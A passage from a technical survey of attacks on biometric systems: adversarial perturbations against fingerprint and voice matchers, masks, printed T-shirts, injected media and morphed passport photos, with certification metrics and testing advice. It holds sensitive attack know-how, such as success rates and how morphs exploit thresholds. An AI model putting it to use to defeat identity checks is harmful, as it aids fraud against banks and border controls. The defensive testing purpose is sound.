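| Removing them | 80% to 85% removed |
| Adding false ones | No effect on the commercial matchers |
| All three together | 10 pixels, 40% removed, 100% added |

Each change in the last row left accuracy above 95% when applied alone, but together they reduced it to nearly zero. These changes were only about twice as large as typical extractor errors, so a poor print can tolerate much less alteration by an attacker than the first three rows suggest. Stretching the print, as happens when a finger presses and twists on the sensor, reduced accuracy more gradually. At realistic levels, it lowered the mated scores more than any of the random errors did.

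### Measured attacks on fingerprint matchers

These errors were random, but Deb and colleagues tested deliberate evasion on two commercial matchers, VeriFinger and Innovatrics, and on DeepPrint. They computed standard pixel perturbations using DeepPrint. Their own method, AdvBiom, uses a neural network to redraw the print with its minutiae moved 20 pixels in random directions, then warps the result. The table gives the false non-match rate on 2,000 pairs at a false accept rate of one in 10,000.

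| Fresh print | VeriFinger | Innovatrics | DeepPrint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Single gradient step (FGSM) | 4.8% | 7.0% | 63.8% |
| Many gradient steps (PGD) | 2.4% | 5.3% | 31.3% |
| AdvBiom | 43.8% | 58.7% | 53.7% |

The commercial matchers seem far more resistant to pixel noise than DeepPrint, but the comparison is unfair because the attacker had full access to DeepPrint's network, while the noise had to transfer to the other two. The DeepPrint column probably also understates the danger. PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack with the same budget but did only half as well, so its settings were probably poor.

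AdvBiom shows that minutiae matchers are vulnerable to perturbations that move the minutiae themselves. On a smaller data set with 1,369 mated pairs, the attack raised the false non-match rate to 78% for VeriFinger and 94% for Innovatrics. It moved the minutiae by 20 pixels, a displacement at which Grosz and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply.

Whether AdvBiom's change to a fingerprint counts as a small perturbation is debatable. A face altered by a few grey levels still shows the same person to any viewer. AdvBiom's output still looks like a fingerprint, but it changes the arrangement of minutiae that identifies a finger, so an examiner comparing the points might also conclude that the prints came from different fingers. In that case, the attack is closer to replacing the print than to perturbing it. It is still a threat where somebody can alter a file to avoid a match, but a buyer can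 learn little from it about how the matcher handles faint noise.

There is less evidence on impersonation. Deb and colleagues tested only evasion with fingerprints, and the MasterPrint attacks used prints that match many people rather than altering one person's print to match a chosen victim. *CAAP* (2026) describes printable patches that mislead neural systems for recognizing palmprints, a related trait that some shops use for payment. The patches transferred between networks and data sets, and training the networks on attack images removed only part of the weakness.

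### Voices and the size of added noise

A speaker verification system turns a recording into a vector called a speaker embedding and compares it with the enrolled speaker's embedding by cosine similarity, so the geometry is the same as for faces. The input is a waveform with thousands of sound pressure values per second, usually scaled to between −1 and 1.

Researchers often measure a perturbation of a waveform by its signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

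SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation).

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the added noise. A limit on the largest change to any value does not determine this ratio. For example, if a perturbation changes every value by 0.01, the SNR is 20 decibels for speech with a typical (root mean square) amplitude of 0.1, but only 9.5 decibels for a quieter recording with an amplitude of 0.03. The same perturbation is therefore much easier to hear in the quiet recording, and easier still in pauses.

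White-box attacks on file inputs can succeed almost every time. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) tested evasion attacks on ECAPA, a widely used speaker network that made the right decision on 99.66% of unaltered recordings. A single gradient step succeeded in about 9% of cases, while PGD, which takes many steps, succeeded in 99.6%. Testing only the single step would therefore have made the network seem fairly robust. The paper's new attack, which alters a compressed representation of the recording instead of the waveform, succeeded every time and took 7 milliseconds per recording, fast enough to alter live speech.

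### What a loudspeaker removes

An attacker who cannot submit a file has to play the recording to a microphone, which distorts the perturbation. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured how much this weakens the attack with three loudspeakers and three phones. They altered recordings by at most 0.01 so that one speaker would pass as another. The test used 11,338 pairs of recordings and clips of about four seconds. Three of their four networks, including ECAPA, start from hand-designed features called MFCCs, which summarise the sound's loudness in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The fourth, RawNet, learns its own features from the waveform.

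| Perturbation computed on | Target | Success as a file | Success after playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% |
| RawNet | ECAPA | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| The three other networks | ECAPA | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% |
| ECAPA | RawNet | 72.0% | 59.4% |
| The three other networks | RawNet | 88.9% | 79.5% |

Perturbations computed on ECAPA were as successful against it after loudspeaker playback as before, while those computed on RawNet lost two thirds of their success against RawNet. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ECAPA's use of MFCCs, which change less when a loudspeaker distorts the sound. Presumably, a perturbation has to alter the broad pattern of loudness to change an MFCC, and that pattern survives playback. A perturbation of RawNet can rely on fine details of the waveform, which the loudspeaker destroys.

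RawNet is not safer as a result, because after playback a perturbation computed on ECAPA worked better against it (59.4%) than one computed on RawNet itself (33.5%). The white-box result is therefore not always the worst case for a system with a microphone, so testers should also play recordings with perturbations computed on other networks.

An attacker can also allow for the distortion. Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict how a recording would sound after playback, and used it to compute the perturbations. With full knowledge of RawNet, the attack's success rate rose from 33.5% to 66.9%, and the transfer attack's success rate against ECAPA rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. The original attack may have lost some of its effect because it stopped as soon as the score reached the threshold, which left almost no margin for distortion. The success rate of a white-box attack described in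 *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also fell from 98% to 50% when the audio was played over the air.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The loudspeaker stood 30 centimetres from the phone in a soundproof studio, and the method used the victim's enrolled recording, which a real attacker would rarely have. Wang and colleagues give no thresholds, only equal error rates of 0.95% to 1.45% for the speech collection they attacked. If they set the thresholds at those error rates, the FMR was about one in 100, which is 100 times NIST's limit for government logins. NIST has dropped equal error rates from its iris test for this reason. The voice experiments need repeating at a strict threshold before a bank could use the results to estimate its risk.

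### Telephone lines

A telephone changes a recording differently from a loudspeaker. A traditional line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which would remove about 61% of a perturbation's power if that power were spread evenly up to 8,000 hertz. The codec, the software that compresses the call, tends to discard detail that listeners hardly notice, so it might also remove much of what remains of a faint perturbation.

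It is uncertain how much the telephone line reduces attack success. Wang and colleagues used phones as microphones but did not send the recordings through calls. The line also removes part of the speaker's voice, so mated scores may fall along with attack scores, and an operator may have set a looser threshold to compensate. An attacker could also include a copy of the codec when computing the perturbation, as Wang and colleagues did with playback. A bank that verifies callers should therefore send both unaltered and perturbed recordings through its actual telephone service and measure the FMR, FNMR and attack success rate at the installed threshold.

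### Hand-built and learned features

None of the hand-built iris and fingerprint systems has faced an attack as well suited to it as PGD is to a neural network, so the results don't show whether hand-built features are harder to perturb than neural ones. Iris codes needed a perturbation limit about ten times larger than faces did, and the commercial fingerprint matchers rejected few prints with pixel noise. But in both cases the researchers computed the perturbation on a neural network, either an imitation of the iris encoder or a different fingerprint matcher. AdvBiom moved minutiae, but in random directions rather than those that would lower the score most.

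The voice results suggest the opposite, because perturbations computed through hand-designed MFCCs survived playback best. However, ECAPA feeds those features into a neural network, so this does not show that a fully hand-designed voice system would be equally weak.

A fairer test would use a search that needs only scores and no gradient, such as the one Kaznacheev and colleagues used for their forehead patch, because it works on both kinds of system. The tester would give each matcher the same number of queries and set each threshold at the same FMR. For fingerprints, the tester should run the search once with a limit on changes in grey level and once with a limit on ridge movement, since the two commercial matchers resisted the first kind of change and failed badly on the second.

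## Testing against physical copies and injected media

A false match happens when two different people's samples score above the threshold by chance. In a presentation attack, a photograph, video or mask reproduces the features of the right person, so a matcher that works correctly will give a good copy a high score. In slides on attacks against face recognition, Marcel cites primary school children in China who showed in 2019 that a photograph of the owner could open a locker secured by face recognition.

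Biometric traits are also not secret. Temoshok and colleagues note that anyone can photograph a face, people leave fingerprints on objects they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris.

### Why a stricter threshold stops few good copies

In the two-normal system used earlier to compare thresholds, mated scores average 6. A perfect copy of the enrolled person would produce the same distribution of scores, so at any threshold the system would accept it as often as the rightful user, at a rate of 1 − FNMR. This rate is 98.9% at an FMR of one in 10,000 and 89.4% at one in a million. The stricter threshold would therefore reject about another one in ten copies, and the same additional share of rightful users.

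Imperfect copies score lower, so the threshold has more effect on them. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems. At a false accept rate of one in 1,000, up to 28.2% of the attacks succeeded. At one in 10,000, none did. The masks were evidently poor enough likenesses to score between strangers and the real person. With only eight people, the test can't show that a strict threshold would stop a better mask.

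Printed photographs and replayed videos are usually much closer to the original. In the studies that Ibsen and colleagues reviewed, unprotected matchers accepted over 90% of them, with few exceptions. One exception was an older algorithm based on inter-session variability, which also rejected many legitimate users at the same threshold. Most algorithms accepted more than 78% of 3D masks, while a version of the inter-session variability algorithm accepted 65.7%.

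Ibsen and colleagues conclude that more accurate matchers seem to be more prone to presentation attacks. A plausible reason is that accurate matchers have learned to ignore differences in light, colour and sharpness between pictures of the same person, and printing or filming a face introduces similar differences. The evidence is only suggestive, because the studies set their thresholds differently and the contrast depends largely on one weak algorithm. Still, a buyer who replaces an old matcher with a more accurate one should repeat the attack tests, since the new matcher may accept copies that the old one rejected.

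### Error rates for the detector and for the whole system

PAD is a second classifier with its own threshold and two error rates of its own. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, use the standard definitions:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD wrongly classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly classifies as attacks.

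Making PAD stricter lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. Researchers often report the value at which the two are equal, which has the same weakness as the equal error rate of a matcher.

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures how often the complete system accepts an attack. To be accepted, an attack must both pass presentation attack detection (PAD) and match the target. A crude mask that passes PAD may still fail to match, and PAD may catch a likeness good enough to match. Testers calculate IAPAR separately for each species, the ISO/IEC 30107-3 term for artefacts made by the same method, because an average over many species can hide one that nearly always works.

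A system can reach an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone, so the figure needs a false rejection rate beside it. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* explains that the 2023 revision of the ISO/IEC testing standard added a measure that combines the two, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR.

### A two-stage example

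Suppose, for illustration, that PAD misses 5% of masks and wrongly rejects 2% of real users. The matcher, set to an FMR of one in 10,000, accepts 80% of the masks that get past PAD. A mask has to pass both stages, so

IAPAR = 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

A real user also has to pass both stages. The matcher's FNMR at this setting is 1.1%, as in the earlier two-normal example, so total false rejection is 1 − 0.98 × 0.989, or about 3.1%.

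The operator wants to accept fewer masks and considers two changes. Lowering the FMR to one in a million reduces the matcher's acceptance of the remaining masks to 70% but raises the FNMR to 10.6%. Making PAD stricter halves the number of masks it misses but doubles the number of users it wrongly rejects.

| Setting | Masks past PAD | Of those, matched | IAPAR | False rejection | RIAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
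| Original | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Stricter matcher | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Stricter PAD | 2.5% | 80% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |

In an invented example, making the matcher stricter quadruples false rejections and stops only one in eight of the masks that previously got through. Making presentation attack detection (PAD) stricter stops half of those masks and adds two percentage points to the false rejection rate. The same pattern will recur whenever copies score almost as high as real users on the matcher.

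Multiplying the PAD pass rate by the matcher's acceptance rate for all masks can understate the IAPAR, because the best-made masks may be the most likely to pass both stages. If 5% of masks pass PAD, and the matcher accepts 60% of all masks but 80% of those that pass PAD, multiplying the two separately measured rates gives 3%, while the true IAPAR is 4%. The safe way to measure the IAPAR is to present the artefacts to the complete system.

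### Setting the matcher and PAD together

RIAPAR is the same for the first and third settings in the table, although the third accepts half as many masks. It weights a percentage point of accepted attacks the same as a percentage point of rejected users, and few operators would agree with that weighting.

The expected performance and spoofability curve (EPSC) lets the weight vary. It replaces the false accept rate with a mixture,

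(1 − ω) × FAR + ω × IAPAR,

where ω, between 0 and 1, expresses how much attacks matter compared with zero-effort impostors. For each ω, the tester uses one set of data to choose the threshold that best balances this mixture against false rejections, and then measures the errors on another set. Plotting the results against ω shows how the system would perform for operators with different concerns. In the original setting above, even a weight of 0.1 gives a mixture of 0.41%, about forty times the FMR, and masks account for nearly all of it.

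ASVspoof 5, the 2024 round of a research competition on fake speech in voice recognition, used a cost instead of a curve. Some of its fake recordings also carried computed perturbations. Its measure for complete speaker verification systems is the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF):

cost(t) = C_miss × π_user × FRR(t) + C_FA × π_impostor × FAR(t) + C_spoof × π_spoof × IAPAR(t).

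This is the expected cost formula used earlier to choose a threshold, plus a term for attacks. "Architecture-agnostic" means the formula depends only on the final decision, so it can be used to compare a system that has separate PAD with one that produces a single combined score.

We use the earlier illustrative costs of £10,000 for accepting the wrong person and £1 for rejecting the right one, and assume that one attempt in 1,000 comes from a zero-effort impostor and another one in 1,000 from somebody in a mask. Per 1,000 attempts, the original setting costs £432, the stricter matcher £474 and the stricter PAD £252. Dividing these by £998, the cost of rejecting everybody, gives 0.43, 0.47 and 0.25, so each setting is better than having no system, and the stricter PAD is clearly the best.

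The result depends on π_spoof, which is harder to estimate than the other inputs because successful attacks go unseen. If only one attempt in 10,000 involves a mask, the original setting and the stricter PAD both cost about £72. Competitions usually report the minimum of the a-DCF over all thresholds, which the organisers can find only after seeing the correct answers. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, so will normally do somewhat worse.

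### A certification test

The FIDO Alliance tests complete systems, with presentation attack detection (PAD) and the matcher working together. The threshold must correspond to the false accept rate the supplier claims, so the supplier can't use an unrealistically strict setting for the attack test alone. The laboratory sorts artefacts into three levels by the time, skill, equipment and source material an attacker would need.

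| Level | Time and skill | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | Printed photographs, photographs on a screen, simple deepfakes from one photograph |
| B | Up to a week, some proficiency | Videos on a screen, paper masks, deepfakes from several images |
| C | More than a week, experts | Silicone and theatrical masks, 3D-printed faces, advanced deepfakes |

The test uses six species from Level A and eight from Level B, and at least four of the Level B species are tailored to the product. The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one artefact of each species for each person, 210 in all. It checks that each artefact is good enough to match, for instance by trying it on a system without PAD. It then runs ten attack transactions with each artefact, or 150 per species and 2,100 in total.

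| Certificate | Limit for each species | Most accepted out of 150 | Limit over all species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login device, lower level | 15% | 22 | none |
| Login device, higher level | 7% | 10 | none |
| Remote identity check | 7% | 10 | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

These limits have become stricter. A draft from January 2018 allowed 20% for most species and up to 50% for the rest. The FIDO Alliance adopted 7% in 2020 and added the 15% level a year later. In 2023 it added deepfake videos shown on a screen to Levels A and B.

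The 7% limit is stricter than it sounds because a product has to stay within it for all 14 species. If attempts are independent, the chances of passing at the higher level for login devices are as follows.

| True acceptance rate for every species | Chance of passing for one species | Chance of passing for all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| 5% | 87% | 14% |
| 10% | 11% | almost 0% |

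A product whose true acceptance rate is 5% for each species of artefact meets the 7% limit but would still fail the test about six times in seven. Suppliers therefore have to aim well below 7%, as the FIDO Alliance notes. The test is less likely to catch a weakness confined to one species. A product that accepts 10% of one species and almost none of the others has an 11% chance of passing.

Some rules favour the supplier. The laboratory sends its recipes well before the test, so the supplier can train PAD on the same species. Level C is not in the required set, so a certificate does not show whether a product resists silicone masks. An attack that produces no usable sample counts as a failed attack. This is right for security, but a product that often fails to capture a sample will also inconvenience real users, and only the false reject rate reflects this.

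The IAPAR also applies to a single transaction, and an attacker may have several. For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance caps the number at five. With an IAPAR of 4%, five independent transactions would have an 18% chance of at least one success. Under NIST's overall limits for logins, the chance would be 87% over the standard 50 tries and 98% over the 100 allowed for systems with PAD. Repeated tries with one mask are far from independent, so the true chances are lower. The tester should still record whether the successes came from a few artefacts that usually worked or from many that worked occasionally, because attempt limits matter much more in the second case.

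### NIST's rules and the exclusion of voice

Temoshok and colleagues require PAD for face recognition in US government logins and recommend it for fingerprints and irises. They require an FMR of one in 10,000 or lower, but only recommend that testing show an IAPAR below 7%. An agency could therefore meet the requirements with PAD that stops very few attacks. Judging by the two-stage example, IAPAR is often a better measure than FMR of the danger from a determined impostor.

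The guidelines set no figure for voice because they forbid voice comparison for these logins. They give no separate reason, but the ban appears among the requirements on presentation attacks, which suggests that Temoshok and colleagues do not trust presentation attack detection (PAD) to keep out recorded or synthetic speech. A public recording may be enough to clone a voice, and an attacker can play the clone to a bank over any telephone, whereas a fingerprint artefact has to touch a sensor.

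The FIDO Alliance certifies voice systems. Its Level A attacks include replayed recordings, and Level B includes recordings of the particular pass phrase and human mimicry. Its overview places sophisticated voice synthesis at Level C, which the required tests don't cover. A bank that relies on this certificate should ask which synthetic voices the laboratory tested, because good voice cloning no longer takes a week of expert work.

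### Printed T-shirts

Testing presentation attack detection (PAD) on new kinds of artefact shows whether it has learned to recognise live people or only familiar artefacts. Ibsen and colleagues studied T-shirts with a face printed on the chest, which border authorities had already identified as a possible means of attack. Their database has 1,608 recordings of 100 shirts. Face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of the recordings, and in earlier work two recognition systems without PAD accepted about 99% of the attacks.

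Generic presentation attack detection (PAD) methods did poorly. The best of the five had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, which Ibsen and colleagues consider typical for attacks absent from the training data. Many PAD methods examine only the cropped face, so they miss the most obvious clue, which is that the face is in the wrong place.

The proposed check for attacks that show a face on the chest uses the whole picture. One program finds faces, another finds people, and the check measures the vertical distance between the top of the lowest face and the top of the person. This distance is small for a normal user and large for an attack. It separated all the attacks in the database from all 152 genuine presentations.

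The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ibsen and colleagues chose the best threshold using the same recordings they tested it on, and the genuine presentations came from only 19 people standing in front of a white wall. The check also assumes that one person is in view, and it would not detect a printed face held where the real one should be, so ordinary presentation attack detection (PAD) has to cover that case. However, the check adds almost no overhead as an extra rule for a supervised gate, and it doesn't depend on recognising the texture of any particular fabric.

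### Fabric masks

A nylon mask printed with a face takes on the shape of the wearer's head, so it lacks the flatness that often gives away a photograph. In forskning.no's *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), which the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wrote and paid for, NTNU professor Raghavendra Ramachandra warns that lifelike masks can deceive systems ranging from phones to entry controls. According to Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026), NTNU's researchers say the nylon masks are cheaper and easier to obtain than silicone ones.

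The underlying experiment is more reassuring than the publicity. Manasa and colleagues, who include Ramachandra, used a phone to record 28 commercially made masks on people and on mannequins. They also recorded 100 people without masks. They tested five published PAD methods that had been trained on other data sets, none of which contained such masks. For each method, they averaged the results of four ready-made versions trained on different combinations of data sets. The table covers masks worn by people.

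| PAD method | Equal error rate, mask on the face | Equal error rate, mask on the back of the head | Real users rejected when PAD misses 5% of masks on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 1.94% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 3.41% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 10.41% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 16.52% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 32.62% |

The best method, CF, missed 5% of the masks while rejecting about 2% of real users, the same setting as in the two-stage example. An attack must pass PAD to succeed, so the IAPAR at that setting could not exceed 5% even if every mask matched its victim perfectly. That would be within NIST's recommended limit of 7%.

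GACD's results varied widely across the four versions. The standard deviation of its equal error rate for masks on the face was 20.8 percentage points, more than the average. CF's results also varied widely for masks on mannequins. It rejected 4.8% of real users when allowed to miss 10% of masks, but 29.5% when allowed to miss 5%, with a standard deviation of 40.7 points. The same method can thus work well or badly depending on the data its developers used, so a buyer has to test the finished product instead of relying on the method's name.

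The actual danger could be higher or lower than the experiment suggests. Manasa and colleagues did not run a face matcher, so their data cannot show how often a mask would be accepted as its victim. They also did not test commercial PAD, which may be better than published methods. In the coloured-light experiments described earlier, two commercial products accepted far fewer prints than a research network did. However, their error rates assume a PAD threshold chosen with knowledge of the masks. A real operator sets the threshold beforehand, using familiar attacks, and it may miss many more than 5% of an unfamiliar kind. Only two of the 28 masks were of women.

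The FIDO Alliance also places masks made of special materials at Level C because experts need a long time to make them, but anyone can order a fabric mask with little more effort than it takes to print a photograph. The alliance expects to move attacks between levels as they become easier. Until it moves fabric masks, a buyer can ask the laboratory to add them as a fifteenth species.

### Injection attacks

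Presentation attack detection (PAD) detects traces of reproduction, such as the pixel pattern of a screen, the texture of paper or the wrong depth. An injection attack bypasses the sensor, so there is no screen or paper to detect. If the attacker injects a genuine recording of the victim, the recording does show a live face, so PAD that classifies it as live is correct by its own definition. A depth camera or infrared sensor doesn't help unless the software checks that the image came from it.

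The IAPAR excludes injection attacks because nothing is presented to the sensor. In the two-stage example, suppose the data stream protection misses 10% of injected videos, and PAD and the matcher accept 95% of those. The attacker then succeeds in 9.5% of attempts, more than twice as often as with a mask, but the certificate still shows an IAPAR of 4%. The tester needs to measure and report presentation attacks and injection attacks separately.

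For remote identity checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the supplier to document its protection against injection and replay. The laboratory verifies the documents but does not attack the product, although the alliance says later versions of the requirements may include penetration tests. The alliance describes challenges as one defence, such as projecting colours onto the face in random order or asking the user to say an unexpected phrase. A stored video cannot respond to these challenges, but software that alters a live video as it plays might. The alliance says only that challenges make attacks more difficult, particularly the less sophisticated ones.

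NIST's guidelines focus on where the data comes from. They recommend that the system determine whether the sensor and device are trustworthy, for example by authenticating the sensor or checking signed information about the device. If a central server makes the comparison, the guidelines require that the server authenticate the sensor or device before capture and that the sample travel over a protected channel. Temoshok and colleagues prefer comparison on the user's own device because an attack on a central server can affect many more people.

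Testing against injected media requires a different method from testing presentation attack detection (PAD). In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a technical specification for it, CEN/TS 18099, which separates the injection method (the route by which false data enter) from the injection instrument (the false picture or video). A product may block a route whatever the video shows, or leave it open and rely on recognising the video as fake. A test plan therefore needs to vary both, since trying many deepfakes over one blocked route doesn't test the other routes, and sending one crude picture over an open route gives little evidence of how the product would handle a good deepfake.

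### What a perfect score shows

Suppliers often announce that a product stopped every attack. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports this result for Idemia Public Security's injection attack detection, which was evaluated by the testing laboratory BixeLab. How much such a result shows depends on how many attacks the laboratory made and how varied they were.

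If the 150 transactions for a single species in the FIDO test were independent, no successes would put the 95% upper bound on the IAPAR at 2%, by the rule of 3. But the transactions involve only 15 artefacts. If each artefact either always works or never does, there are effectively 15 trials, and the bound rises to 18%. The true bound is somewhere between the two, and the laboratory could narrow the range by making more artefacts instead of presenting the same ones more often. If the product doesn't respond at all to a material, the rules also let the laboratory stop after at least three artefacts and record an IAPAR of 0%, so a buyer should ask how many presentations each 0% is based on.

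Pooling all 14 species gives no successes in 2,100 transactions, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. That bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same mixture of species, and attackers will look for kinds of artefact that the laboratory did not try.

Counting trials is even less informative for injection. Software tends to behave the same way each time, so repeating a blocked method a thousand times may reveal little more than trying it once, and a method that succeeds once can often be repeated at will. It is more useful to know which methods and instruments the laboratory tried, how much time and skill it put in, and which versions of the app, browser and operating system it tested. An update to any of these three can allow an attack that was blocked during the test.

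Published results are also skewed towards products that did well. Under the FIDO Alliance's rules, the laboratory may give its report only to the supplier and the alliance, and only the supplier may share it further. Products that failed rarely appear in the news. The report to the supplier must state the IAPAR of the most successful species, so a buyer can ask the supplier for that figure and treat a refusal as a possible sign that it is poor.

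Government tests are less exposed to this selection if the government also publishes the failures. The US Department of Homeland Security runs its own tests of remote identity verification. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department is extending them to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. An applicant who submits a forged document and a matching deepfake gives the matcher two pictures of the same invented face. The matcher will correctly report a match, so only the checks on the document and the video can stop the fraud.

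## Morphed enrolment photos and corrupted templates

A corrupted stored sample has to get past the checks only once, whereas a mask or an injected video has to deceive the system every time it is used. Once the sample is stored, the attacker shows an unaltered, live face to a working camera, so there is no fake or injected input for PAD and injection checks to detect.

The best-known example is a passport that two people share. An accomplice applies with a photograph blended from both faces, and the official accepts the likeness and issues a genuine passport. Busch (2025) reports in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems* that Slovenian police found more than 40 such cases at Ljubljana airport in the 12 months to September 2021. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* reports that several passengers on one flight had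 passed through automatic gates before a Polish border guard noticed one of them. The passengers had paid €15,000 to €30,000 each and hoped to reach Canada. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and Ngan and Grother (2025) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that the known cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work.

### The template between two people

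The templates of two unrelated people, a and c, are roughly at right angles. The unit vector halfway between them is

m = (a + c) / √2,

which, as noted earlier, scores about 0.707 against both. Suppose a fresh sample scores 0.70 against its owner's template a and 0 against c. Its score against m is 0.70/√2, or about 0.49, and the same holds for the other person. A threshold of 0.30 therefore accepts both people, each with a margin of 0.19.

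The threshold would have to rise above 0.49 to reject this sample, but some rightful users' scores are not much higher than that. In the illustrative table below, mated scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each person makes one attempt against the ideal midpoint.

| Threshold | Rightful users rejected (FNMR) | Morphs that match both people |
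|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.003% | 99% |
| 0.40 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 0.707 | 53% | almost none |

Only a threshold above 0.707 excludes the midpoint regardless of which samples the two people present. Here, such a threshold would reject more than half of all legitimate users.

Accomplices who look alike do even better. *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) shows that the best possible template for two people at an angle θ has a similarity of cos(θ/2) with each. If their templates score 0.20 against each other, that similarity is 0.77, and the fresh sample scores 0.54 instead of 0.49.

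### How real morphs differ from the midpoint

An attacker has to produce an image, and *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) notes that the ideal template, the midpoint between the two people's templates, is easy to compute but hard to convert into one. Older software aligns landmarks such as the eyes and mouth in the two photographs and blends the pixels, without using the midpoint as a target. According to *Worst-Case Morphs*, the results of this method and of early generative networks fall short of the midpoint.

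Newer methods come closer by working with the templates themselves. In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) blend representations derived from two people's templates and use a generative model to produce the face. They found the resulting morphs about as effective as those from landmark software, which had long been the most dangerous kind. They compared methods using the morphing attack potential, an ISO/IEC 20059 measure of how many morphs match both people in at least a given number of fresh pictures and on at least a given number of recognition systems. A morph that succeeds once by luck therefore adds little to the score.

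A morph may also resemble one person more than the other, for instance to satisfy the official who sees the accomplice. If the morph's template is 30 degrees from the accomplice's and 60 degrees from the other person's, and each person's sample scores 0.70 against their own template, then the accomplice's sample scores 0.61 against the morph and the other person's scores 0.35, so a threshold of 0.30 still accepts both.

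### Measured acceptance of morphs

*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) tested EdgeFace, a small open network, on 2,175 landmark morphs made from photographs of 102 people. The table combines those results with error rates on two sets of real photographs, one taken under controlled conditions and one with varied lighting and expressions.

| Threshold | FMR, controlled photographs | Morphs that match both people | FNMR, controlled | FNMR, varied |
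|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.567 | 1 in 330,000 | 41.6% | 0.00% | 14.2% |
| 0.597 | 1 in 330,000 | 29.9% | 0.08% | 19.1% |
| 0.656 | 1 in 500,000 | 8.8% | 0.55% | 32.8% |
| 0.678 | below 1 in 500,000 | 5.1% | 0.90% | 38.9% |
| 0.719 | below 1 in 500,000 | 0.8% | 2.57% | 53.0% |

At a looser threshold of 0.492, 73.4% of the morphs matched both people, although the false match rate on controlled photographs was only one in 140,000. That rate is 14 times stricter than NIST's limit for government logins. If the enrolment and checkpoint photographs were both good, an operator could raise the threshold enough to stop most of these morphs and still reject few travellers. The same threshold would reject a third to a half of travellers if the photographs were varied.

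The morphs did lean towards one person. By interpolation, the typical morph scored about 0.70 against the nearer person and 0.55 against the other.

Apila took the thresholds from synthetic faces, and the results depended heavily on the choice of set. EU rules set an FMR of one in 2,000 for the central matching system of the new Entry/Exit System. At that nominal rate, one synthetic set gave a threshold of 0.518, which let 63.4% of morphs match both people, and another gave 0.663, which let 7.6% match both. The EU rules do not say how member states should set the thresholds for their own border checks.

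One of Apila's figures is probably a mistake. At a threshold of 0.630, only 2.5% of morphs reportedly matched both people, but at the stricter 0.640 the share was 13.6%, which is impossible for the same morphs and network. The test also covers only one network, and Apila does not specify whether the morphs were compared with new photographs of the two people, which would normally score lower, or with the ones used to make the morphs.

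NIST tests commercial matchers on morphs at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports its findings as of May 2026. Over seven years, the miss rates of matchers from five leading developers had fallen markedly on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all.

A more accurate face matcher can be more vulnerable to morphs, which Busch calls the morphing attack paradox. A better network gives strangers lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold and keep the same false match rate. The lower threshold makes it easier for rightful users to match, but also for morphs. In the illustrative table, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.30 raises the share of morphs that match both people from 22% to 99%. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more accurate matcher will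 cope better with morphs. NIST hopes that training networks to tell twins apart will also solve the morph problem, since such networks would have to reject faces that are very similar but not the same.

### Detecting a morph

A morph detector has its own threshold and two error rates. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs it misses, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photographs it flags as morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test with results last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors by their MACER at a BSCER of three in 1,000.

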